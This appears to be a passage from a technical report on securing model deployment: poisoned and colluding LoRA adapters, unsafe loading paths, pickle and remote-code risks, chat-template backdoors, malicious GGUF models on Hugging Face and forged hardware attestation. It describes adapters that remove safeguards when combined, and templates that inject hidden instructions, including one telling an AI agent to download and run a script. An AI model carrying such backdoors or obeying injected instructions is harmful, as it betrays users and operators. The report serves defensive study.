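Ordinary acceptance rules work fairly well against infected merges. The merged file has a new digest that the original author's signature does not cover, so the attacker has to publish it from another account. Liu, Zhong and colleagues argue that people will try adapters from strangers because they are small and easy to swap, which seems right for hobbyists. An organisation that trains its own adapters is more exposed to poisoned training data, because its own pipeline would then produce and sign the backdoored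 adapter.

### Adapters that are harmful only together

Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, trained pairs of adapters to behave well alone but remove the model's safeguards when combined. One adapter wrote in Shakespearean style and the other did mathematics, and both improved the model at those tasks. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with on HarmBench, a set of test prompts that Ding did not use in training.

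| Model | No adapter | Style only | Mathematics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 68.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 60.5 |

On AdvBench, the prompt collection that also supplied training examples, each adapter scored 0% alone, while the pairs scored 98% to 100% by one automated judge and 80% to 91% by a stricter one. The pairs did this without a secret phrase. General knowledge scores barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

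To check that merging in general wasn't the cause, Ding combined each of the Llama adapters with an unrelated coding adapter. Compliance was 16.4% for one combination and 4.3% for the other. The coding adapter alone raised compliance from 5.6% to 16.0%, although it wasn't designed to do harm. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) similarly warns that merging a safety adapter with one that adds a capability can dilute the safety behaviour, and recommends reporting the worst result across tasks as well as the average.

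A detector called PEFTGuard classified both of Ding's Llama adapters as benign, though its training data contained nothing like them. Testing the combinations directly is slow. A hub with 10,000 adapters has about 50 million pairs. The organisation's 50 adapters make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. At ten minutes per test, the pairs alone would take 204 hours of server time, more than a week.

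Both digest pinning and a signer rule would accept Ding's pair, because each adapter is a genuine file that passed its tests. The operator also needs a rule about which adapters may run together. vLLM's limit of one adapter per prompt helps, but someone can still merge two adapters and load the result.

### Loading adapters into a running server

vLLM can load adapters when it starts or while it is running. The documentation describes these routes:

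| Route | Who causes the load | Where the files come from |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up option | Whoever writes the start-up command | A local folder or a Hugging Face repository |
| Loading request | Anyone with access to the loading address | The path given in the request |
| Local-folder plugin | Any user who requests an adapter that isn't loaded yet | A folder with the requested name |
| Hugging Face plugin | Any user who requests an adapter that isn't loaded yet | A repository on the operator's list |

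vLLM describes no check of an adapter's digest or signature for any of them. The routes amount to place and name rules, and the start-up option is no exception if it gives a repository name. The operator can state which base model an adapter belongs to, but the documented purpose of that field is to display the adapter's parent in the server's list of models. For one family of models, the engine also accepts the caller's description of how the adapter's weights are arranged. A wrong description produces garbage answers with no error when the adapter loads.

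Run-time loading also lets a caller replace an adapter without changing its name. Reinforcement-learning systems use this to update an adapter continuously during training. On a production server, two requests to the same adapter name a minute apart can therefore run on different weights.

vLLM turns off run-time adapter loading by default. Its *Security* page calls it "not a secure operation" and advises operators to let only trusted administrators reach the loading address. The engine's API key can't enforce this restriction because the same key protects both chat and loading requests. An application given the key to use the model could also load an adapter, unless a proxy in front of the server blocks it. vLLM also lists an address that updates the model's weights among those that require no key, so an attacker who can reach it may be able to change the weights $W$ to which an approved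 adapter is applied.

Some tools nevertheless depend on run-time loading. One is AIBrix, a system that manages groups of model servers. The prerequisites in its *Lora Dynamic Loading* documentation include the vLLM setting and an adapter hosted on Hugging Face or compatible cloud storage.

Red Hat (2026) recommends leaving run-time loading off and specifying approved adapters at start-up. It sells products that enforce this, but the advice matches vLLM's own. In Red Hat's simulation, which used invented data, a 35 MB adapter made the model try to email confidential-looking research results to an outsider while giving the user a normal reply. The email tool only wrote to a local file, so nothing was sent. Red Hat also advises operators to pin adapters by digest in a private registry. However, its sample start-up command contains only a folder path with a version number, although a comment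 describes the adapter as digest-pinned. vLLM will read whatever is in that folder, so another program has to check the digest first.

### What an adapter's record should contain

Spoczynski and Melara argue that integrity checks for adapters must cover the base model and the adapter and preserve the cryptographic link between them. They add that current attestation systems cannot vouch for a composition of models, adapters and prompt templates. A signed record could supply much of this link. For one of the organisation's weekly adapters, it might look like this:

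| Field | Example | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter digests | SHA-256 of the weight and configuration files | Altered or substituted files |
| Base model | Digest of the approved 4-bit copy's manifest | Use with an untested base model |
| Scale and matrices | $\alpha/r$ = 1, all main matrices | A stronger or partial version of the adapter |
| Combinations | None | Untested merges |
| Release and expiry | Week 41, valid for 14 days | Use of an old adapter |
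| Origin | Digests of the training data and training container | An adapter from outside the pipeline |

The base model's digest should identify the exact copy that the organisation tested. If some servers run the 16-bit weights, the record should include a second digest, and the organisation should test the adapter on both copies. The 14-day validity period leaves an extra week if one release fails.

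"None" is a sensible default for permitted combinations. If a product needs two adapters together, the organisation can test that pair and list the partner's digest, the merging method and the two scales. It then tests a few pairs each week instead of 1,225. Ding measured how the model's preferences shift along the path from the base model to the merged one. The results suggest that the attack would still work after small changes in scale, so it would be a mistake to test one setting and forbid only that one.

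A loader that uses the record would work as follows:

1. Check the record's signature, release number and expiry date.
2. Compare the base model's digest with that of the model it has already verified and loaded.
3. Hash the adapter's files and compare them with the record.
4. Check that the server's settings match the listed scale, matrices and combinations.
5. Pass those same files to the engine, from storage that nobody else can write to.

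vLLM's documentation describes none of these checks, so the organisation would have to write its own loader. Hashing all 50 adapters takes about ten seconds at 2 GB per second.

The record doesn't control which customers may use which adapter. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* describes a working service for one fixed adapter, but leaves to future research how to tie each request to an adapter's identity, the client's permissions and the owner's policy. This gap matters less when one organisation owns all 50 adapters.

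### An open signer rule or a generated list

The organisation could use an open signer rule, under which its servers accept any adapter whose record carries the training pipeline's signature. This rule needs no further work when new adapters appear. Alternatively, a release job could check the 50 new records each week, write their digests (1,600 bytes in total) to a list and sign the list.

A list that admits every validly signed adapter is hardly stricter than the signer rule. The list is much more useful if the job that builds it runs on a separate system with its own signing key, tests each adapter and requires exactly 50 names. Someone who stole the pipeline's key would then also have to compromise the release system or replace a real adapter with a malicious one that passes the tests. They also couldn't sign an adapter and send it to a single server between releases, which the signer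 rule would allow.

Withdrawing an adapter is also easier, since the signer rule needs a separate list of forbidden digests.

The generated list can cause an outage if the release job fails or a server doesn't receive the new version. Weekly releases leave time to fix this, particularly if last week's adapters remain valid for a few more days. Neither approach stops a backdoor that came from poisoned training data and passed the tests.

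For 50 adapters a week, the generated list looks clearly better, because most of the extra work is done only once. The open signer rule makes more sense for a reinforcement-learning system that replaces its adapter every few minutes, because a separate release job would not have time to test each version. Such a system should be isolated from the servers that answer customers.

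## Inference code and model files that act as code

Some parts of a model release can open files or run commands on the server because they contain programs or determine which programs run. An adapter that contains only numbers can't do this, although it can change a model's answers.

| Part | What it can run | When |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in pickle format | Functions that the file names | During loading |
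| Python files in the repository | Any code | During loading, if the operator allows it |
| Configuration | Nothing itself, but it selects the Python code that builds the model | During loading |
| Chat template | A small program that writes text for the model to read | Before every answer |

### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) explains that one of these instructions calls a function with arguments that the file supplies. If an attacker makes the file call a function that runs system commands, the attacker's code runs before the program uses any weights. PyTorch's traditional format builds on pickle and has the same weakness. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading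 function has by default allowed only a limited set of functions, but the caller can turn this restriction off.

Casey and colleagues compare eight formats and mark only safetensors as safe. This division is coarse because the other formats differ in what an attack requires. A pickle payload runs as soon as a program loads the file without restrictions, whereas the paper's attack on ONNX, another common format, also needs a script that extracts the payload from the file's metadata and executes it.

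Pickle has become less common among new models but hasn't disappeared. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models used it in 2023. *DITTO* (2026) found 9,544 pickle files in 929 recently created, popular Hugging Face repositories, or 9.3% of those it sampled. The samples differ too much to show how fast pickle use is declining.

Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models, by contrast, rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. *PickleBall* (2025) suggests this is partly because publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle copy for older software. Repositories with both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month, and many of the users who downloaded from them may never have loaded the pickle copy.

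Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels them according to the result. Of the 8,859 files in *DITTO*'s sample with a valid result, it labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". An operator who rejected every "caution" file would lose about a third of these 8,859 files. The labels also don't block downloads. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes adapter files that ran commands and contacted outside servers when PyTorch loaded them. Hugging Face had flagged their repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. When a server fetches adapters automatically, nobody is checking for the warning.

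### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the tensors, followed by their values. The format has no instruction for calling a function. The loader also rejects a file if the listed tensors don't exactly fill the space after the header, so nobody can attach a program to the end. An attacker can still hide data in the least significant bits of the weights, but another program has to extract and run it.

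Safetensors can't store the model's architecture. The configuration file names a Python class that defines it, and the loading library usually supplies that class. If the library doesn't have it, the publisher can include it in a Python file in the repository. Switching to safetensors therefore removes code from the weight file, but the model still needs code to run. The switch also doesn't protect against backdoors in the weights or a malicious chat template, which is in a separate file.

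Even so, refusing pickle files is an easy improvement for the organisation with 50 adapters. Its training pipeline can save the adapters as safetensors, and its loader can reject any other format.

### One switch for a whole repository

Hugging Face's Transformers library won't run a repository's own Python files unless the caller sets the `trust_remote_code` option. When the option is on, the library downloads those files and runs them with full system privileges, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. PyTorch Hub has a similar option, `trust_repo`.

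The option is a very broad origin rule, with no digest, signer or list of approved files. A user may read the code before turning the option on, but the permission isn't limited to the version they read. If an engineer reviews a Python file on Monday and puts the option in the server's start-up command, the server will also run whatever the repository's owner uploads on Friday. The option works like the name rule but carries more risk, because altered Python code can steal the server's passwords as well as change the model's answers.

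Pinning a commit limits the permission to one version of one repository. For important models, it is better to copy the reviewed code into the container image, where it is tested and signed like the rest of the software. The organisation's Llama model needs neither measure because the main libraries already include its architecture, so the permission can stay off on every server.

### The 2026 Diffusers flaws

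For one library, leaving the option off wasn't enough. Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. In July 2026, Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, described several ways for a repository to run its own code even though the user had not allowed it. Diffusers loaded a model in four steps:

1. It downloaded the configuration file.
2. It checked whether the repository wanted to run custom code, and stopped if the user hadn't allowed that.
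3. It downloaded the remaining files.
4. It read the configuration again from disk, found the code for the model and ran it.

The flaw CVE-2026-45804 arose because one request fetched the version of the repository to check and a separate request fetched the version to run. Unless the user had pinned a commit, each request fetched the latest version at that moment. If the owner changed the repository between the two requests, the check examined a harmless version and the loader ran a different one.

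The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds and existed only when the files weren't already on the machine. For a repository with 10,000 fresh downloads a day, a change would fall within some user's gap about once in 29 attempts. The attack is therefore a poor way to target a particular company, but it could work for an attacker who didn't care whose machine ran the code.

The other flaws didn't depend on timing:

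| Flaw | What the check examined | What the loader ran |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | File names, using one rule to recognise custom code | A file that only the loader's slightly different rule recognised |
| CVE-2026-44513, first variant | The model's repository | Code from a second repository |
| CVE-2026-44513, second variant | Nothing, because the model was in a local folder | Code from a repository on the hub |
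| CVE-2026-44513, third variant | Nothing, for the same reason | Code in the local folder |

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), the check was part of the download step instead of the step that loads code, so any route that avoided the download also avoided the check. This explanation is more general than that of Zaban and Shani, who trace all the flaws to the two separate requests, which explains only the first flaw.

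The local-folder variants affect operators who follow security researchers' advice to copy important models to private storage, because Diffusers skipped the check for those copies. According to The Hacker News, the library's maintainers advised users who couldn't update immediately to search local copies for unexpected Python files.

Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library loads a Python module. All earlier versions are vulnerable. Zaban and Shani say Hugging Face released this version on 30 April 2026. They also reported a related flaw in Transformers that affects users who have already turned on `trust_remote_code`. Some loading routes don't keep using the commit they started with and fetch a newer code file instead. The library prints a warning but still runs the new code.

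The general rule for both downloads and files on disk is to check the bytes that the program will use, when it uses them. The checker and the loader also have to interpret those bytes in the same way, which they did not do in CVE-2026-44827. Pickle scanners have the same problem, because a scanner might approve a file that does something else when Python loads it. *PickleFuzzer* therefore searches for files that different pickle implementations read differently.

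### Templates that add hidden instructions

A chat template is usually a program in the templating language Jinja2, so it can add its own text as well as format the conversation. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes an attack that adds fewer than ten lines to existing templates, which can be hundreds of lines long. When a certain phrase appears in the user's message, the altered template inserts a hidden instruction. Across 18 models and four inference engines, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present and did not measurably change when it was absent.

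The attack also got past every defence that two benchmarks for AI agents offered against malicious instructions. Filters on the user's input can't find the hidden instruction because the template adds it separately. Hugging Face's automated scans didn't flag the altered files either.

Inference engines can run templates in a restricted environment with no access to the operating system. This prevents templates from running code on the server, which a 2024 flaw in the Python version of llama.cpp allowed. It doesn't prevent the less serious attack, in which a template adds malicious text to the model's input, because templates normally write text for the model.

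Templates are among the easiest files to pin. The same researchers counted only 3,130 distinct templates in more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. SHA-256 digests for all of them would take 100 kB, and the organisation needs only one or two. It has to compute the digests from the files its servers will load. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, which disclosed the technique in 2025, warned that attackers could make a repository display a clean template online while users download a different one.

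### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

By late 2026, attackers were using malicious templates in real attacks. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan on 26 November of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by the next day. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of GGUF repositories in the scan as 226,310, so about one in 45,000 was malicious.

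Düzgün publishes a free tool for finding such files and benefits if the threat looks serious. The "victims" in the title are downloads, as the article acknowledges, and nobody knows how many computers the malware infected. The evidence that the files were real is better. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. It also found a model on another hub, Ollama, whose file had the same SHA-256 digest as one of the malicious files. Five is probably a minimum, since a scan like this can find only the tricks it looks for.

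Three of the models came from an account called `timdedid`. When a user's message contained a common two-word phrase, their template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack would work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands.

The other two models, from an account called `Mir2k`, had a Windows trojan after the last tensor, in a part of the file that GGUF engines ignore. The template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. Loading the model did not start the trojan, but if the user ran that command, it extracted and started the trojan. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, which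 excludes most large weight files.

Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. An operator who tried one of the models on 25 November, noticed nothing strange and approved it by name would have received the malicious template with the next download. Pinning the digest would have prevented this, but the approved file would still have contained the trojan, so every server would have stored a copy that could be extracted later.

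Pinning therefore lets an operator decide when a model changes, but someone might approve a template change too quickly because it looks minor and the previous version caused no trouble. Each new version needs a full inspection, including the file's structure. A GGUF file's header shows where the weights should end, so a checker can reject any file with unexplained data after that point. ThreatRoundup also advises operators to give the engine a separate, reviewed template instead of using the one in the model file.

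### Signatures that leave out some of the files

Many applications also have a wrapper, a script that builds the model's prompt and formats its answer. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) hid a malicious function in the combination of a wrapper and its settings file. The wrapper altered the model's answers only if a hidden marker in the wrapper matched one value in the settings file and the wrapper's own text matched another. Someone who examined only one file would have had trouble seeing what the two did together.

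For safety, the researchers made the wrapper add only a harmless banner or disclaimer. The underlying answers stayed nearly as accurate, and accuracy on one sentiment test fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%, so an ordinary benchmark would probably not have revealed the change.

On the five main models, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence, and in 75% to 82% when the defender signed the weights but not the wrapper or settings. The paper attributes the cases where it did not appear to the way software displayed, read or filtered the output. Signing the weights would not have stopped the attack, because the signature has no effect on a script that runs after the model has answered. The signature check would have passed every time, since nobody had changed the weights.

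Signing and verifying the whole bundle stops the attack, because an altered wrapper no longer matches the manifest. Arif and colleagues argue this from how signatures work and did not measure it, but the argument holds if the server requires a signature from the right party. The server must also reject files that aren't in the manifest. Otherwise, an attacker could leave the signed files alone and add a script that the application loads automatically.

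The attack is somewhat artificial because it needs a secret key in the server's settings, and the paper doesn't explain how an outside attacker would put it there. A victim who runs a stranger's wrapper has also already given that stranger the chance to run ordinary code. The gap in the signatures is realistic, though, because developers often copy wrappers from demonstrations and then edit them. Meta's signature can't cover a wrapper that the organisation's own engineers wrote, so the organisation should create and sign a second manifest covering everything it deploys, including the wrapper and its settings.

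### The engine and its dependencies

The inference engine normally arrives in a container image with Python and many other libraries. If the operator requests the image by digest instead of by a movable tag, the digest fixes every library in the image. But it does not cover anything the container downloads after it starts. If a start-up script installs the latest version of a package, two servers with identical images can run different code. Blocking such downloads in production makes the digest a much more reliable guide to what code is running.

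The organisation also has to control what goes into the image. Python's package installer, pip, can require a digest for every package and refuse any that don't match. That doesn't help if a package was already malicious when the organisation recorded its digest. Arif and colleagues cite a 2022 incident in which a compromised PyTorch dependency let attackers steal SSH keys, which people use to log in to servers.

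### GPU kernels compiled on the server

Some of an engine's code doesn't exist until the server starts. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on the graphics chip, for example to multiply two matrices, and has nothing to do with the Linux kernel. Engines include many ready-made GPU kernels but often compile more of them on the server, because the fastest version depends on the type of GPU and the model's dimensions. PyTorch's compiler does this, as does Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. The process is roughly as follows:

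1. The engine generates source code for an operation.
2. A compiler turns it into machine code for the GPU.
3. In many cases, the compiler also builds a small library for the main processor, which prepares the data and starts the GPU kernel.
4. The engine saves the results in a cache folder and loads them.

The server made these files itself a moment ago, so rules that require a known origin handle them badly:

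| Rule | What happens to a newly compiled library |
|---|---|
| Digest pinning | The server rejects it, unless the operator has already compiled exactly the same bytes |
| Signer | The server rejects it, unless the server has its own signing key, which an intruder could also use |
| Place | The server rejects it, unless the operator exempts the cache folder and everything else that gets written there |
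| Process | The server can accept it if a trusted party vouches for the compiler and its inputs |

The process rule fits best, but the server itself would have to issue the statement, so an intruder who controls the server could issue false statements.

A strict IPE policy would also block the library for the main processor, but not the GPU's machine code, because Linux treats that code as data that the engine passes to the GPU driver. The policy can therefore stop the engine from starting, but it can't control the code that does nearly all of the model's arithmetic.

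Exempting the cache folder lets the engine run but gives attackers a place to put their own libraries. An operator can reduce the risk by letting only the engine's account write there and emptying the folder at every restart. Sharing one cache between servers is more dangerous. PyTorch's compiler saves some cache entries with pickle, so anyone who can write to a shared cache may be able to run code on every server that reads it.

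### What precompiling costs

The operator can avoid most of these problems by compiling the kernels before release. A build machine with the right type of GPU starts the engine, loads the model and processes requests of the expected sizes. The release job then puts the resulting cache on the signed volume with the engine, where the servers can read but not change it. The volume's hash tree covers the GPU code as well as the libraries, so every server gets the kernels the organisation tested.

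The organisation needs a separate set of kernels for each combination of engine version, GPU type and model copy. With monthly engine releases, three types of GPU and both the 16-bit and 4-bit models, that makes 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 sets a year. If each set takes 20 minutes to build, the total is only 24 hours of machine time. Keeping one GPU of each type available for builds is probably harder.

The larger drawback is that the cache may lack a kernel needed for a new driver or an unexpected request size. The engine will then try to compile it, and a strict policy may block the result, causing an error in the middle of a customer's request. Running the new release in audit mode first would reveal many of these cases. The operator can also turn off as much run-time compilation as the engine allows and accept slower kernels. The loss of speed varies with the model and GPU, so the operator has to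 measure it before deciding.

Precompiling also lets servers start faster. The 50 weekly adapters shouldn't add to the work, because GPU kernels depend on the size of an adapter's matrices and not on the numbers in them. The same kernels can serve each week's release as long as the adapters keep the same rank and layout.

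## Proving to a remote party what is running

The organisation can check the files on its own servers, but a customer who sends prompts over the internet can't. Sharif lists the risk of silent substitution, in which a provider replaces a good model with a cheaper one without telling anyone. The organisation has the same problem when it rents machines from a cloud provider. Remote attestation gives the outside party hardware-signed evidence of what software a machine has loaded.

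### From challenge to acceptance

Suppose a hospital uses the organisation's 70-billion-parameter model. The server has an Intel processor with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which isolate a virtual machine from the rest of the server and encrypt its memory. Attestation could then work as follows:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware records digests of what it loads, much as in measured boot. One register covers the initial image and others cover components loaded later.
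2. Software inside the virtual machine creates a key pair for receiving requests. The private key stays inside.
3. The hospital's client sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the nonce, a digest of the public key and the firmware's security version.
5. A verifier checks the report.
6. If the report passes, the client encrypts the hospital's prompts so that only the holder of the private key can read them.

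The nonce stops the server from replaying a report it made before someone changed the software. The public key stops the operator from forwarding the challenge to a clean machine while another machine answers the prompts.

Documentation from Prem, an AI company, describes the verifier's checks. The signing key must have a valid certificate chain from the chip maker, the nonce must be the right one, and the code's digest must match a published value. Debugging must also be off and the firmware recent enough. Leaving out the last check, and writing $m$ for the measurements, $n$ for the nonce, $p$ for the public key's digest and $\sigma$ for the signature, the verifier accepts if

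$$k \in K, \quad \mathrm{Verify}(k, H(m \,\|\, n \,\|\, p), \sigma) = \text{true}, \quad n = n_{\text{sent}} \quad \text{and} \quad m \in R.$$

$K$ is the set of hardware keys that the chip maker has certified, and $R$ is the set of reference values, the measurements that the verifier considers acceptable. Checking that the measurement $m$ is in $R$ is digest pinning, and checking that the key $k$ is in $K$ is a signer rule. Even the digest check depends on origin, because the hospital has to get $R$ from someone.

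A remote party may have someone else check the attestation evidence. When the security company CENSUS tested TDX with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs on Google Cloud, it used verification services run by Intel and NVIDIA. This is convenient, but it means the same companies certify the keys and judge the evidence. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI wants providers to support attestation of everything a system's security depends on. It advises users to adopt the technology only when the expected benefit exceeds the development cost.

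### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Its main purpose is to keep users' data private, even from Apple's staff. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server ("node") runs only programs on an Apple-signed list, which nobody can extend while the node is running. The nodes have no remote shell and block code compiled at run time, so no new program can appear after the node's software is measured.

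Before sending a request, the user's device checks each candidate node's certificate and attestation. It then looks up the node's measured software release in a public transparency log and shares the request's decryption key only with nodes whose release is listed. Apple can add releases to this log but can't remove one without detection. This makes it hard for Apple to secretly run special software for one user, since that software would also need a public entry.

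The device still accepts any release that Apple logs. Apple publishes the software images for outside inspection within 90 days of logging them, so a device could rely on a release that no independent researcher has seen.

Apple makes the chips, certifies their keys, runs the service and writes the software on the user's device that checks the evidence. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes a similar system for ordinary hardware, objects that the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party. The security company Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple does have an outside observer monitor its hardware checks before a server goes into use. That should help against tampering by suppliers or individual employees, but much less against a decision by Apple itself.

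Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, examined how far outsiders can verify the system. Apple publishes only part of the source code, and researchers can't rebuild the programs to compare them with the published images. The researchers therefore altered the access tokens stored on their own devices and watched how the service responded:

| Test | Expected from Apple's source code or documentation | Result |
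|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the signature on a long-lived token | The node rejects the token | The node accepted it |
| Combine tokens from two devices | The node finds that they don't belong together | The node accepted them |
| Reuse a one-time token | The token's name implies that it works once | It worked two to five times |

These faults concern who may use the service, and none of them exposed a user's prompts. But they show that someone reading the published source could be wrong about what the attested software does. The signature check is in the source but seems to be switched off. Dittmar and colleagues did not establish why. A setting might explain it, since ConductAtlas's record of the contents list in Apple's security guide includes properties that can change a node's behaviour at run time.

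Apple protects the weights on a Private Cloud Compute (PCC) node from alteration in the same way as the operating system. But its commitment to publish measurements covers code, and Apple doesn't say in its description of PCC that the log includes digests of the weights. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can run the node software on a Mac, but with demonstration models. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) adds that a log entry doesn't prove what a model, a setting or a file without code will do with private data.

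Without a weight digest to compare, Dittmar and colleagues had to judge from the model's answers whether it had changed. They repeated selected benchmark questions between December 2025 and early March 2026, got the same results and concluded that the model had not changed. Using the method from Apple's 2024 tests, they measured a lower score than Apple had on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One explanation they suggest is that Apple had tested a slightly different model from the one it deployed. If Apple published the tested model's digest with its scores and included the deployed model's digest in the attestation, outsiders could check whether the two models were the same.

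### Confidential computing on GPUs

A GPU with confidential computing extends a protected virtual machine to the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. The processor and the GPU each supply their own evidence. The main verifier is often the model's owner, who wants to run the model on someone else's hardware without revealing the weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process:

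1. The model's owner builds and signs a virtual machine image and encrypts the weights. It gives the decryption key to a key service, with rules for releasing it.
2. The operator of the hardware sets up the firmware and GPU and starts the image.
3. The virtual machine sends its attestation to the key service.
4. The service releases the key only if the image, hardware and policy are the approved ones.
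5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the hardware operator must not see unencrypted weights, their keys or decrypted memory. Here, the attestation covers the image that loads the weights, not the weights. If the encryption also detects tampering, the operator can't substitute another file, which protects the model's owner. A remote user such as a hospital learns much less about which model is running, because the owner could encrypt a different model with the same key without changing any measurement.

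The loader can close this gap by hashing the weights and adding the digest to the signed evidence. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes a base model and its adapter once at startup. The system links later evidence about each answer to that digest, the inputs and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). The verifier first has to trust the loader, because the hardware measures the loader and the loader reports the digest of the weights. A startup hash also can't reveal later changes to the weights in memory.

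| Design | Are the weights measured? | Who supplies the reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | The node protects them from alteration, but Apple promises public measurements only for code | Apple, through its log |
| NVIDIA's key-release process | No, only the image that loads them | The model's owner |
| Trusted Model Environment | Yes, once at startup | Whoever publishes the expected digest |

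The hardware's signature has to cover the weight digest. Sharif's draft proposes a deployment record that contains a weight digest, a key for signing answers and a hardware report, all signed by the provider. But the draft doesn't require the hardware report to include the digest or the key, so a dishonest provider could pair a genuine report from one machine with the digest of a model that the machine never loaded.

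Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, can also help with quantised copies. Liu and Tsai mention it as an alternative to re-derivation. A third party could quantise Meta's weights on such a machine and publish the evidence with the 4-bit copy. Anyone checking the copy would then have to trust the hardware, but wouldn't need to reproduce the compiler's rounding.

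### Frequent updates and secret weights

Even a harmless security fix changes the measurement, and a different number of CPUs or GPUs or amount of memory can change it too. With a new image every month and three server configurations, the organisation would have to publish 12 × 3 = 36 reference values a year. Building the weekly adapters into the image would raise that to 52 × 3 = 156, so the loader should report the adapters' digests separately.

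Publishing the values is easy to automate, but the hospital still has to decide whether to accept each new one. Haldar and colleagues' 2004 objection to hashes applies here too. The hospital can inspect each release, rely on an auditor or, as most customers probably will, accept whatever the organisation logs. The client also needs protection against rollback, because an append-only log keeps old releases.

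For an open model such as Llama 3.3 70B, the hospital can download the files and compute the expected weight digest itself. It can't do this for the organisation's private adapters, and most developers of the strongest models keep their weights secret. With a digest of unpublished weights, a customer can only check whether the weights have changed since the last report, which would still expose a silent substitution, or compare digests with another customer to see whether they get the same model. If the digest changes every week, the customer can't tell from it whether the provider has improved the model or swapped it for a cheaper one.

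An auditor with access to the weights could test them and sign the results together with the digest. The hospital would then know that the tested model is the one answering its prompts, provided it trusts the auditor and the hardware. An audit without attestation is weaker, because approval of a design doesn't show what a particular server is running today. Google launched Private AI Compute, its service for private AI requests, with an external auditor's approval of the design and a plan to add further attestation.

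### TEE.fail and the forging of evidence

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the general term for protected areas such as a TDX virtual machine. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device between the processor and its memory. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

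The device records encrypted data on its way to and from memory. Intel's and AMD's encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted bytes. The researchers used these patterns to extract secret keys from TDX and from AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory, which current servers use, while two related attacks that appeared a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on the older DDR4.

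An attacker who has an attestation key can forge a report. The attacker copies the expected measurement from the list of reference values, adds the customer's nonce and the attacker's own public key, and signs the result. The report passes verification because the chip maker certified the key. A weight digest in the report would be equally unreliable. Researchers have also used stolen attestation keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation, running AI workloads without protection while the evidence indicated that they were protected.

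Needing physical access is a serious obstacle for an outside hacker but not for the company that runs the data centre, and customers often want attestation because they don't trust that company. The attacker may not need access to the customer's server at all. If the verifier accepts any key Intel has certified, a key from a second-hand machine in someone's home could sign a false report about a server elsewhere.

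According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. Both consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to withstand. Some other weaknesses are easier to fix. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2025 discovery that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the processor's low-level instructions, which let attackers load malicious versions. A chip maker can fix such a flaw with an update, and verifiers can then require the newer version. An update wouldn't stop TEE.fail, which worked on updated machines. A full fix would probably need new hardware with different memory encryption.

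### Two roots of trust on Google Cloud

The most relevant response in 2026 came from Apple, which extended PCC to Google's data centres in June, using Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* doesn't mention TEE.fail, but it says the system doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop attacks from outside the virtual machine. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet. If devices or auditors check reports against the ledger, a key from a second-hand server should be useless, because that server isn't listed.

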